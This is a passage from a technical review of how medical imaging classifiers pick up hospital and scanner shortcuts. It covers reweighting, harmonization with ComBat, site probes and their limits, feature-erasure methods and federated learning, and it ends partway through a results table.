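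The effective sample size falls quickly as the imbalance increases. In the most skewed cohorts that Zech and colleagues built, one hospital had 990 pneumonia cases and the other had 10. Each of those ten images would get a weight of 50, so a single wrong label among them would matter a great deal, and the 1,000 cases would have an effective sample size of about 40. If a hospital had no cases, as in the early COVID-19 collections, the formula would divide by zero.

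The developer can instead discard images until all four groups are the same size. Here that would leave 5,412 images, or 3.5% of the data. Balancing gave mixed results in the X-ray tests described earlier.

### Weighting and unlearning together

Weighting alone can leave a model dependent on features that mix disease and site. Suppose one measurement equals the disease signal plus the machine's brightness, and a noisier one equals the disease signal minus the brightness. In weighted data, the best prediction relies more on the first measurement because it has less noise, so some brightness remains. That remaining brightness will cause errors at a hospital where brightness is strongly linked to disease. Adding the two measurements equally would cancel it.

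Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, developed a method for this problem called NuRD. A "nuisance" is a factor, such as the scanner, whose link to the diagnosis varies from place to place. The method has two steps:

1. Train a model to predict the diagnosis from the nuisance alone, and use its predictions to weight the images. Another version generates artificial images in which nuisance and diagnosis are unrelated.
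2. Train the diagnostic network on these data, with a penalty if the nuisance is related to the diagnosis and the features taken together.

Because weighting has already made the nuisance and the diagnosis unrelated, this penalty amounts to requiring the same features within each diagnosis.

Puli and colleagues mixed chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, two datasets from different hospitals. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy images came from CheXpert. In the test set, they reversed these shares. Half the images in each set showed pneumonia, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy. A model that relied only on recognising the hospital would score 90% on the training set and 10% on the test set.

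| Method | Accuracy, same mixture | Accuracy, reversed mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89% | 37% |
| NuRD with generated images | 70% | 41% |
| NuRD with weights | 75% | 61% |

On the reversed mixture, the weighted version did much better than ordinary training, but only 11 points better than guessing. The images were tiny (32 × 32 pixels), which may have limited every method. Puli and colleagues couldn't train a shortcut-free model for comparison, because the collections don't record all the factors that link an image's appearance to its diagnosis.

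NuRD also used a four-pixel border around each image as the nuisance, instead of the hospital label. The border should contain no sign of pneumonia but does contain traces of the hospital, which makes it useful when site labels are missing. Ordinary training on images without the border gave only 39% on the reversed mixture, so the shortcut was also present in the centre of the images. NuRD can remove cues in the centre only to the extent that the border contains information about them.

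The penalty can also remove useful information. For example, if a machine makes all lungs look pale, a network could use that information to help classify a pale patch as normal or abnormal. Puli and colleagues prove that in some cases any model that satisfies their penalty does worse than one that uses the whole image.

### Disease as a covariate in harmonization

Harmonization has the same problem. Suppose a disease thins a brain region by 0.30 mm, and the scanners at two sites measure thickness identically. Site A has 50 patients and 10 healthy people, and site B has 10 patients and 50 healthy people. The average thickness is 0.20 mm lower at A than at B, only because of the disease. Setting both sites to the same average would shrink the apparent thinning from 0.30 mm to 0.17 mm.

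ComBat can avoid this if the developer includes the diagnosis as a covariate, because it then estimates the site effect by comparing people with the same diagnosis. But the estimate is never exact, and any error shifts the measurements of everyone at a site together. Most people at A are patients and most at B are healthy, so the error looks like an effect of the disease. Researchers who then analyze the data as if it had no site effects will be too confident in this false difference.

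Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, showed that a site with n_P patients and n_H healthy people contributes 1 / (1/n_P + 1/n_H) to the effective sample size. In the example, each site contributes 8.3, for a total of 16.7. An analysis that ignores the sites compares 60 patients with 60 healthy people, which gives an effective sample size of 30, 1.8 times too high. In a large study with the same proportions, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time would give them about 14% of the time, and collecting more people in these proportions wouldn't lower that rate.

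Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed a gene-activity study that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version. Several batches contained samples from only one of the two drugs. After batch correction using ComBat with treatment as a covariate, 2,011 genes appeared to differ between the drugs, compared with 11 when batch was included in the final statistical model instead. They recommend including batch in the model, but this is less useful for a classifier that must work at a new hospital, where nobody has estimated the site effect.

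Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction*, showed that the correction can also make a later analysis too conservative if the batches differ greatly in spread. They address this by calculating the correlations that the correction creates between samples and including them in the later analysis. These studies used gene data, but according to the review *Image harmonization*, the same limitations apply broadly to any harmonization method.

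Sites can also fail to overlap in other characteristics, such as age. Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, show that ComBat must then extrapolate and can reverse the difference between two sites. They match people across sites before applying ComBat, much as Dinsdale and colleagues ran unlearning only on the overlapping ages. If there are too few matches, their method returns no result. In 27 brain-imaging datasets, it sometimes returned no result where standard methods returned a confident one.

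### Local prevalence as useful information

When the hospital is known, its disease prevalence is legitimate evidence. For the classifier that detects 80% of pneumonia cases and clears 90% of other patients, a positive result multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 at any hospital, but the odds before the test depend on how common pneumonia is there.

| Hospital | Prevalence | Chance of pneumonia after a positive result |
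|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 34.2% | 81% |
| NIH | 1.2% | 9% |
| Indiana | 1.0% | 7% |

The real classifiers showed a similar pattern. Zech and colleagues set the cut-off at each hospital to catch about 95% of cases. At Mount Sinai, 49% of their jointly trained classifier's positive results were correct, compared with 1.5% at the NIH. A model that gave the same probability for the same finding at both hospitals would be badly wrong at one or both.

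A network can learn the local prevalence by recognising the hospital, but it is safer to supply the prevalence explicitly as a prior, meaning the probability of disease before anyone looks at the image. Staff can check an explicit prior, update it during an epidemic, and adapt it to a new hospital such as Indiana's by changing one number. A network that infers the prior from the image might mistake an Indiana image for one from Mount Sinai and report an 81% chance of pneumonia instead of 7%. Badgeley and colleagues also worried that doctors would count the same evidence twice, which is easier to avoid when the prior is explicit.

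Using one prior for a whole hospital multiplies every patient's predicted odds of disease by the same amount, so it can't change the patients' ranking or the AUC within that hospital.

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, extend the idea to cases where the new prevalence is unknown. They train a model to predict the diagnosis y and a nuisance label z together, using an adjusted loss that discourages shortcuts between them. For a new hospital, they correct its predictions with

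p_new(y, z | x) ∝ p_old(y, z | x) × p_new(y, z) / p_old(y, z).

To estimate p_new(y, z), the method starts with the old mix of labels, predicts the labels of unlabelled images from the new hospital, and averages the predictions to get a new mix. It repeats the prediction and averaging until the mix stops changing.

The method was tested on CheXpert by varying the link between y and z in the test images. As the link moved away from its value in training, models trained in the ordinary way got steadily worse, while the AUC of the invariant models stayed flat. The adapted models did better than the invariant ones, particularly when the link was strong in either direction, because the nuisance z then revealed the most about y.

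The method assumes that images with the same diagnosis and nuisance label look alike at the old and new hospitals, so it is unlikely to help with an unfamiliar scanner. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that using some attributes in this way may be unacceptable or forbidden, even if it improves accuracy.

An explicit prior can also be wrong. Mount Sinai's 34.2% figure includes cases that were only possible, so using it as a prior would overstate the chance of actual disease. A hospital-wide figure also averages over differences between departments, such as those between Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department.

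## If site can no longer be predicted from the features, are they site-invariant?

Features that no longer predict the site are not necessarily site-invariant. Site-invariant features have the same distribution at every site, so no classifier could use them to predict the site better than guessing. A study can only show that the classifiers it tried failed to do so. Researchers train these classifiers, called site probes, to predict the site from images or features, and use their scores to measure how much site information is present. Another common mistake is to assume that the diagnosis depends on the site whenever a probe can easily identify the site.

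### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is a poor score when some sites are much larger than others. Suppose hospital A supplies 80 test images and hospitals B and C supply 10 each. A probe classifies 90% of A's images correctly, 60% of B's and 30% of C's. Its accuracy is 81%, hardly better than the 80% it would get by always predicting "A". Balanced accuracy averages the three hospitals' rates, which gives 60%, compared with 33% for always predicting "A".

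Saman Rahbar, in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, rescales balanced accuracy so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With K sites, the score is

d = max(0, (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)).

For the three hospitals, d = (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.40.

### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

A probe gives only a lower bound on the site information in the features. That information is

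I(site; features) = H(site) − H(site | features),

where H(site) is the uncertainty about the site beforehand and H(site | features) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer of the features. A real probe can't do better than the ideal observer, so its average log loss on new data is at least as large as the second term, apart from sampling error. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) therefore uses H(site) minus the probe's loss as a lower bound, although its own subject is language models.

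With two equally common sites, H(site) is 1 bit. If a probe predicts the site with a loss of 0.3 bits, the features hold at least 0.7 bits of information about it. If the probe can only guess, its loss is 1 bit and the lower bound is 0 bits, which is true of any features. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) recommends reporting this loss because accuracy gives a looser bound.

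Whether a probe fails also depends on the patterns it can detect. When Vanchhay and colleagues subtracted each hospital's mean from their stomach-slide features, a linear measure of the difference between hospitals fell from 35.96 to 0.54. The subtraction was bound to lower this measure, which compares little more than the means. A nearest-neighbour probe still identified the hospital for 71% of slides, well above chance.

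Another problem with adversarial training is that the features adapt to one adversary. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets and used gradient reversal to hide the writer's race, sex or age. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was about 50%, which is chance. They then froze the features and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data.

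| Main task and hidden attribute | New classifier, ordinary training | New classifier, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions another user, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions another user, sex | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions another user, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but very little for sex and age. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed everything. The accuracy of the adversary used in training is therefore not an acceptable measure of what remains.

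### The audit of harmonized brain scans

In harmonization studies, some researchers train a probe on the raw scans and apply it unchanged, as a "frozen" probe, to the corrected ones. Others, including Dinsdale and colleagues in their work on brain age, retrain the probe on the corrected output. A frozen probe can fail simply because the corrected images differ from the scans it was trained on, even if the site is still easy to predict from them.

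In October 2026, Islam and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. They used the autism collection ABIDE I, with one slice per person, and harmonized the slices towards the scans from New York University (NYU). They ran seven methods, three of them in two versions, which gave ten sets of output. They then tested probes on 90 people from the other 16 sites. The table gives balanced accuracy, where chance is about 0.06.

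| Images | Frozen probe | Same recipe, five random seeds | Five probes trained four times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.95 | 0.81–0.98 | 1.00 |
| ComBat for each pixel | 0.27 | 0.26–0.37 | 0.28–0.42 |
| Histogram matching | 0.44 | 0.27–0.59 | 0.55–0.68 |
| CycleGAN | 0.31 | 0.13–0.59 | 0.44–0.54 |
| StarGAN, aggressive | 0.21 | 0.18–0.54 | 0.65–0.81 |
| StarGAN, conservative | 0.83 | 0.66–0.89 | 0.94–0.99 |
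| DLEST-style, 1,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.96–1.00 |
| DLEST-style, 1,500 steps | 0.67 | 0.65–0.82 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Diffusion, first draw | 0.37 | 0.24–0.63 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Diffusion, second draw | 0.35 | 0.30–0.62 | 0.50–0.59 |
| HACA3 | 0.25 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.23–0.33 |
| Blur (no harmonization) | 0.07 | – | – |

The choice of random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images, should not matter much, but probes that differed only in their seed scored from 0.13 to 0.59 on the same CycleGAN images. A researcher who trained only one probe could have reported either near-complete success or clear failure at removing site information. Checking the probe on raw scans would not have prevented this, since one probe scored 0.98 on them and 0.20 on the CycleGAN images.

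The last row is a control that does nothing to make sites alike. Islam and colleagues blurred the raw slices, which moved their brightness values further from NYU's. The frozen probe's performance still fell almost to chance, because it assigned nearly every blurred image to Yale. Checking which site the probe predicts can reveal this problem, since successful harmonization should make scans look as if they came from NYU. The probe labelled 52% of the CycleGAN images as NYU and none of the blurred ones.

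HACA3 passed that check, with 40% of its images labelled as NYU, and training the raw-scan probes for longer did not change the result either. The result changed only when a probe was trained on HACA3's output, which let it identify the site with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for the frozen probe. A probe given only the number of pixels at each brightness reached 0.71. For histogram matching, CycleGAN and diffusion, probes trained on raw slices scored 0.33 to 0.45, and probes trained on the output scored 0.87 to 0.91.

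A high site-prediction score after retraining doesn't prove that harmonization failed. The outline of the head alone predicted site with a balanced accuracy of 0.73 to 0.86. Age, sex and diagnosis gave only 0.22, so most of the outline's accuracy probably comes from how each site positioned, framed and sampled the head, though anatomy may contribute. A method that preserves the shape of the head, as it should, will also keep this information. Islam and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the brain alone. On HACA3's output, image probes then did no better than the brain's outline, but the brightness probe still scored 0.48 when trained on the output, compared with 0.10 when trained on raw scans.

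Measures of image similarity would not have shown whether site differences had been removed. One DLEST-style output was the most similar to its input, but its brightness values moved only a quarter as far towards NYU's as CycleGAN's did. The two diffusion draws differed more from each other than from the original scan, so a single draw can't represent the diffusion method.

The audit is too small to rank the methods. It had between two and 15 test subjects per site, and Islam and colleagues wrote their own untuned versions of every method except HACA3. The audit can still show that a low frozen-probe score is not evidence that site information was removed, because that takes only a few counterexamples.

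### What an untrained network reveals

Rahbar's August 2026 study examines the opposite case, in which a probe can predict site from the features. He used three versions of a network called SwinUNETR: one pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, one pretrained on CT scans, and one with random, untrained weights. He averaged each version's features over the whole scan and trained a linear probe to predict the site. The table gives the chance-corrected score d for the deepest layer, with six sites from each of two autism collections.

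| Input to the probe | ABIDE I | ABIDE II |
|---|---|---|
| Network pretrained on brain scans | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Network pretrained on CT scans | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Untrained network | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Image shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, no network | 0.95 | – |

The untrained network's features predicted site as accurately as the pretrained networks' features did. Two other untrained architectures gave similar scores on ABIDE I (0.92 and 0.99). The shrunken image was also enough to predict site, although its voxels were about 14 mm across and it predicted the patient's sex with a score of only 0.33. The site signal was already in the scans, and the networks preserved it. Rahbar did not remove the skull or align the heads, so the framing that Islam and colleagues detected probably explains part of the signal.

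Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features left at least 95% of the site score. Other differences between the people scanned, such as how much they moved, could still contribute.

Without these controls, a probe score of 0.95 would look like something the network had learned in pretraining, and a developer might try to lower it with cleaner training data. Rahbar argues that site information has to be removed deliberately instead. The comparison covers only two pretrained models with the same architecture, so pretraining may add site information in other cases, as the results of Grisi and colleagues suggest for tissue slides.

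Rahbar also shows that comparing networks on a single split of the data can be misleading. On one split, a pretrained network beat the untrained one by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons for sex, age and diagnosis, but when results were averaged over 50 splits, it did so in only one.

### Iterative null-space projection

One way to remove site information from finished features is iterative null-space projection, introduced by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. For two sites, it works as follows:

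1. Train a linear classifier to predict the site from the feature vector x. Its weights form a direction w.
2. Subtract the part of x that lies along w: x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w. The classifier now gives every image the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected features, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing.

For example, if x = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then w·x = 2 and w·w = 1, so x′ = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of w and x′ is then 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

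The method guarantees only that linear classifiers will fail to predict the removed attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues used it to remove gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

Rahbar used it on the brain scans, where it cut the site score in the last layer from 0.94 to 0.07. When he predicted sex at sites left out of training, balanced accuracy rose from 0.580 before removal to 0.626 after, but the gain was not significant. For segmentation, he took the site directions out of all five stages of the network, and the Dice overlap at sites left out of training fell from 0.84 to 0.18. The overlap for the thalamus fell from 0.88 to 0.04. When he took out equally many random directions, the overall overlap stayed at 0.83.

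Rahbar concludes that the directions that encode site also encode anatomy. That is plausible, but the random directions are a weak control, because a random direction in a large feature space usually holds little of the variation between images. The segmentation decoder had also been trained on the original features, so retraining it might have recovered some of the loss. There was little reason to remove site information, since a decoder trained on only two sites had already reached 0.84 at the others.

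### When site and disease are linked

Projection works worst when the site predicts the disease. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe trained to predict a concept such as site may then also use disease features, even if the site features alone would give perfect accuracy.

In the worked example, let the first number in x measure disease and the second measure the scanner. A clean probe would use the direction (0, 1), but one that has learned the link between scanner and disease might use (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out that second direction leaves only 0.8 × disease − 0.6 × scanner, so a diagnostic model that had used the first number alone now has to use the scanner as well. Its accuracy will probably fall, and a researcher could wrongly take that fall as evidence that the model had relied on the scanner all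 along. Kumar and colleagues found both kinds of damage in text classifiers, and adversarial removal also left much of the unwanted information behind.

A newer method, LEACE, makes the smallest linear change that gives every group the same average features. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fully trained linear probe must then have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the correction. This follows from the algebra, so it is not evidence that the correction works on new patients.

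Two sites can also have the same average feature value but differ within each diagnosis. Suppose 80% of hospital A's patients have a disease and 20% of hospital B's do. The disease raises a feature by 1.0, and A's scanner lowers it by 0.6. The feature then has the same average at both hospitals, but among patients with the same diagnosis it is 0.6 lower at A.

| Average value of the feature | Hospital A | Hospital B |
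|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Healthy patients | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| All patients | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A linear probe can fail to identify the hospital across all patients but identify it easily among sick patients alone or healthy patients alone. He et al. proved that when a binary hospital label is linked to the diagnosis, no correction can equalize the hospitals' average features both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal of the disease.

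He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, with a chest tube as the unwanted information and a collapsed lung as the diagnosis. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so the two are strongly linked. After LEACE, the features still revealed the tube within each diagnosis. The erasure had appeared to work because a probe given only the features was worse at detecting a tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis. A version that equalized the averages within each diagnosis recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. The same reasoning applies to hospitals with different disease rates, although He and colleagues did not test site labels.

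### Features can reveal the site without changing the diagnosis

In their follow-up study of Parkinson's disease, Souza and colleagues tested for shortcuts by retraining only the last layer of a diagnostic network to predict scanner or site. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined what this test can show, using race and sex in chest X-rays. The table gives the AUC for telling each racial group from the others.

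| Network before the last layer | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never seen an X-ray, so it can't have learned to use race in diagnosis. Yet it scored as high as the disease detectors. A probe can therefore succeed even when the diagnosis ignores the attribute.

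Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, varied how much information about age a model encoded and measured how its behaviour changed. The model's task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and age was a possible shortcut. They trained 125 networks with a second output for age, and scaled its gradient from strongly positive, which encourages the network to encode age, to strongly negative, which discourages it. If age is a shortcut, networks that encode it more strongly should have error rates that differ more between age groups.

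When Brown and colleagues chose training images in which age predicted the disease, networks that encoded age more strongly clearly tended to be less fair (a rank correlation of 0.67 between encoding and unfairness). The correlation was weak in the original data (0.22) and not significant in balanced data. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, the measure of unfairness was 0.038 after biased training and 0.002 after balanced training, so the strength of the encoding alone would not have revealed the difference. A developer could run the same test with scanner labels and record the AUC at held-out hospitals, though this would require training many networks.

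### Comparing directions

An easier test is to check whether the diagnosis and the site depend on the same directions in feature space. Glocker and colleagues trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together, then applied principal component analysis to its features. Sex dominated the first component, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. This suggests that the network encoded the three mostly separately. They warn that inspecting plots can miss weak associations, and their statistical tests did find some association between race and the predicted diagnosis.

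*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) turns the idea into a number. It trains a linear layer for the diagnosis and another for the scanner on the same features, then computes the cosine of the angle between their weights:

cos = (w_diagnosis · w_scanner) / (‖w_diagnosis‖ ‖w_scanner‖).

A cosine near 0 means that the two layers use unrelated directions. In a network that recognised the fetal body part in an ultrasound image, a new layer could identify the scanner with an AUC of 0.91, but its weights were almost at right angles to those for the body part. As a check, other experiments in the paper used training data in which most images of each body part came from one scanner. The cosines rose, while accuracy on the main task stayed about the same.

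The cosine can miss a shortcut when features are correlated. If the diagnosis score uses only feature 1, the scanner score uses only feature 2, and the features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the cosine is 0 but the two scores are still correlated at 0.8. Also reporting the correlation between the scores within each diagnosis would be safer.

### Changing the image and watching the prediction

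The most direct test changes either the site signature or the disease and leaves the other alone. DeGrave and colleagues did this for single images by swapping markers. *RadEdit* does it at scale, using an image generator to erase signs of COVID-19 from X-rays while keeping the traces of the hospital. It tests two classifiers, one trained on positives and negatives from different sources and the other on positives and negatives from a single source. Both should classify all 2,774 edited images as negative.

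| Classifier trained on | Accuracy, original mixture of sources | Accuracy, edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| One source | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The first classifier still classified almost every edited image as positive, so it was responding to the source. The second classifier was a control, and its steady accuracy suggests that the edits removed the disease.

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) simulated a change of scanner instead in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained a generator on X-rays labelled by scanner make, then redrew each test image as if the other make had taken it. Across 18 pneumonia classifiers, the change in performance on the redrawn images had a correlation of 0.93 with the change on real images from the other make. The correlation was 0.30 for sharpening, the best of the simple alterations.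 On mammograms, the test usually predicted the direction of the change correctly but underestimated its size.

Such a generator needs images from the new scanner, and if that scanner serves sicker patients, converting an image to its style may also add signs of illness. Scanning the same specimen on different scanners avoids this problem. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) reports on three models that graded the same prostate slides from three scanners. Average agreement between scanners was 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, and most disagreements were by a single grade. Rescanning can't test for differences in staining, and doctors can't ethically repeat X-rays just to test a classifier.

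A developer who can't alter the images can rearrange the test set instead. *DDxBasis* (2026) describes a test that compares two AUCs. One pairs sick patients from the X-ray view where a disease is common with healthy patients from the view where it is rare, and the other does the reverse. A classifier that relies on the view will do much better on the first. The gap was 0.225 for the view and 0.046 for the rotation of the film, which leaves black corners in the image. With the corners filled in, the rotation gap was 0.051, so the classifier was not using them. The view gap may partly reflect real differences between the patients, which rearranging can't remove.

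Predicting the diagnosis from site alone also shows how accurate a site shortcut could be. In *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism*, the site label alone predicted ADHD with 66.0% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for the model based on brain scans. For autism, the figures were 55.0% and 64.3%. The ADHD model could therefore have got nearly all its accuracy from site, but the autism model must have used other information too.

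### What to report

A claim that features no longer reveal the site needs the following evidence. The first two items draw on recommendations by Islam and colleagues, and the third on Rahbar's.

- **Retrained probes:** Scores for several probes trained on the corrected output, including a nonlinear one, with the range across random seeds. The people in the test set should not have helped to fit the correction.
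- **Checks on the probes:** Their scores on uncorrected images, and after training on shuffled site labels, which shows the chance level they actually reach.
- **Simpler inputs:** The same probe on the raw image and on an untrained network's features, and for brain scans also on the head outline and the brightness values alone.
- **Results within each diagnosis:** Separate scores for sick and healthy patients, especially if the disease is more common at some sites.
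- **Uncertainty:** A confidence interval for every score. With two equally common sites and 100 test scans, a probe that gets 50% right has an interval of about 40% to 60%, so it can't rule out a modest amount of site information.
- **Cost:** The accuracy of the diagnosis or segmentation at held-out sites before and after the correction.
- **Use:** At least one test of whether the prediction changes with the site signature. If it doesn't, the remaining site information may be harmless, and removing it could do more damage than leaving it in.

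## Can hospitals learn site-invariant models without sharing images?

Hospitals can train a good shared model without exchanging images, but this doesn't guarantee that the model is site-invariant. Most methods that aim for site-invariance require hospitals to share other information about their images. In tests at new hospitals, these methods have improved only slightly on plain averaging. Researchers tested two of the methods below only at hospitals that took part in training.

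Most of the remedies described so far require pooling images or features from several hospitals, which privacy rules and data agreements often prevent. Federated learning treats each hospital as a client and keeps its images on site.

### Federated averaging

The standard method, federated averaging, repeats three steps:

1. A central server sends the same model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own images for one or more passes.
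3. The hospitals return their parameters, and the server averages them.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FedDG*, write the average as

θ = Σ_k (N_k / N) θ_k,

where θ_k are the parameters from hospital k, N_k is its number of images and N is the total. In an invented example, three hospitals train a pneumonia classifier with two weights, one for a round side marker and one for a lung opacity.

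| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Average by size | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 600 | 300 | 100 | – | – |
| Weight for a round marker | 2.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.3 | 0.33 |
| Weight for an opacity | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The shared model relies more on the marker than on the opacity, although the marker points the other way at C. This is what ordinary training would tend to do. If each hospital takes a single gradient step on all its images, the average is exactly one step of ordinary training on the pooled images:

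Σ_k (N_k / N)(θ − μ∇R_k) = θ − μ∇R_pooled.

Here μ is the step size and R_k is the average loss at hospital k. With more local steps the two are no longer identical, but the averaging still does not favour the opacity.

Averaging models trained at different hospitals can even produce a shortcut that is useless within any one hospital. Suppose hospitals P and Q are equally large, 34% of P's patients and 1% of Q's have pneumonia, and the current model gives every patient an 18% chance of having it. P's scanner adds a noise pattern to all its images. At P, 18% is too low, so training raises both the model's constant term and its weight on the noise. At Q, 18% is too high, so training lowers the constant term, but it doesn't change the noise weight because Q's images lack the noise. When the server averages the two models, the changes to the constant term roughly cancel, and the higher weight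 on P's noise remains.

### Why the usual remedies need changes

Each hospital is both a client and an environment, but it can't compare its images with another hospital's. A scanner classifier trained at a hospital with one scanner has examples of only one class, so it can reach 100% accuracy by always predicting that scanner.

Invariance penalties have the same problem. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (*Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization*, 2023) applied methods such as IRM and CORAL separately at each client. When a client holds data from only one source, these methods reduce to plain training. Many harmonization methods also assume joint access to the sites or paired scans, according to the survey *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025). Distributed versions of ComBat exist, but Hoang (*Distributed Harmonization*, 2024) notes that ComBat must be refitted with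 data from every site when a new one joins. Hoang's alternative clusters similar data so that a correction can also cover an unknown site.

### Participating hospitals and new ones

A federated model can improve at the hospitals that train it without being any better prepared for a new one. FedBN, a method from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *FedBN*, shows the difference. It uses batch normalization, a common network layer that rescales each feature x:

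output = γ(x − m) / s + β.

The mean m and standard deviation s come from the images, and the model learns γ and β during training. In FedBN, each hospital keeps all four values and shares only the other parameters. If a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 at one hospital, and 20 and 5 at another, then a value of 12 at the first and a value of 25 at the second both become 1 before γ and β are applied.

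Li and colleagues tested FedBN on functional brain scans of 370 people from four sites in the autism collection ABIDE I. The table gives the accuracy of distinguishing autistic people from controls.

| Training | New York | Utah | Michigan | UCLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data only | 58.0% | 73.4% | 64.3% | 57.3% |
| Federated averaging | 62.7% | 73.1% | 70.7% | 64.7% |
| FedBN | 65.6% | 75.1% | 68.6% | 65.5% |

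FedBN did better than averaging at three sites and worse at Michigan. Most of these differences are similar in size to the variation between repeated runs (standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.9 points).

A new hospital has no FedBN normalization values of its own. Li and colleagues propose that it use the average γ and β of the existing clients and calculate m and s from its own images, which requires no diagnoses. They tested this only on handwritten digits, where accuracy on two altered collections was 92.5% and 94.6%, compared with 91.3% and 93.6% for federated averaging. In a medical setting, subtracting the new hospital's mean could remove some of the disease signal, as it can in harmonization.

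### Exchanging amplitude spectra

Liu and colleagues designed FedDG to work at new hospitals. It relies on the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The amplitudes of the broadest waves mainly affect overall brightness, contrast and colour, while the phases largely determine where the edges are.

Each hospital adds the amplitude spectra of its images to a bank that all clients can use. During local training, a hospital draws a spectrum from every other hospital and mixes its low-frequency part with that of its own image:

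A_new = (1 − λ)A_own + λA_other,

with λ chosen at random between 0 and 1. If one wave has an amplitude of 100 in the hospital's image and 140 in the borrowed spectrum, λ = 0.5 gives 120. Combining the new amplitudes with the original phases produces an image with the same anatomy in a different style, so the expert's outline of the organ still applies.

Each training step makes a trial update on the original images, measures the error on the restyled copies, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on both the originals and the copies. Another loss term separates features at the organ's edge from those just outside it, where segmentation errors are common.

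This should weaken shortcuts based on brightness or contrast, but it would probably not remove a side marker, since the marker's shape and position depend mostly on the phases and on higher frequencies. Che, Wu and colleagues also argue in *FedDAG* that recombining the styles of existing hospitals may not prepare a model for a hospital whose style lies outside that range.

### Reweighting the hospitals

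Generalization adjustment changes the averaging step instead. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Domain Generalization with Generalization Adjustment*, give more weight to hospitals that the shared model fits badly. Each hospital reports a gap G_i, which is the shared model's loss on its data minus the loss of its own locally trained model. The server starts with equal weights a_i and updates them each round:

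a_i ← a_i + d(G_i − Ḡ) / max_j(G_j − Ḡ),

where Ḡ is the average gap and d limits the size of the change. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

In the three-hospital example, suppose the gaps are 0.10 at A, 0.20 at B and 0.60 at C, where the marker misleads the shared model. With d = 0.05, the hospitals' weights change from 0.333 each to 0.300 for A, 0.317 for B and 0.383 for C. The shared model's weight for the marker is then 0.15, compared with 0.33 under an equal average and 1.3 under federated averaging.

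Sharing one gap per round reveals much less than sharing spectra. But a large gap can come from a hospital's own model memorizing a few noisy images rather than from a shortcut, and giving that hospital more weight could then make the shared model worse.

### Results at hospitals outside training

The table compares these two methods with plain averaging on sources not used in training. The optic disc is where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the cup is the hollow at the disc's centre.

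| Task | Training sources | Method | Plain averaging | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the optic disc and cup (Dice) | 3 hospitals | FedDG | 0.850 | 0.870 |
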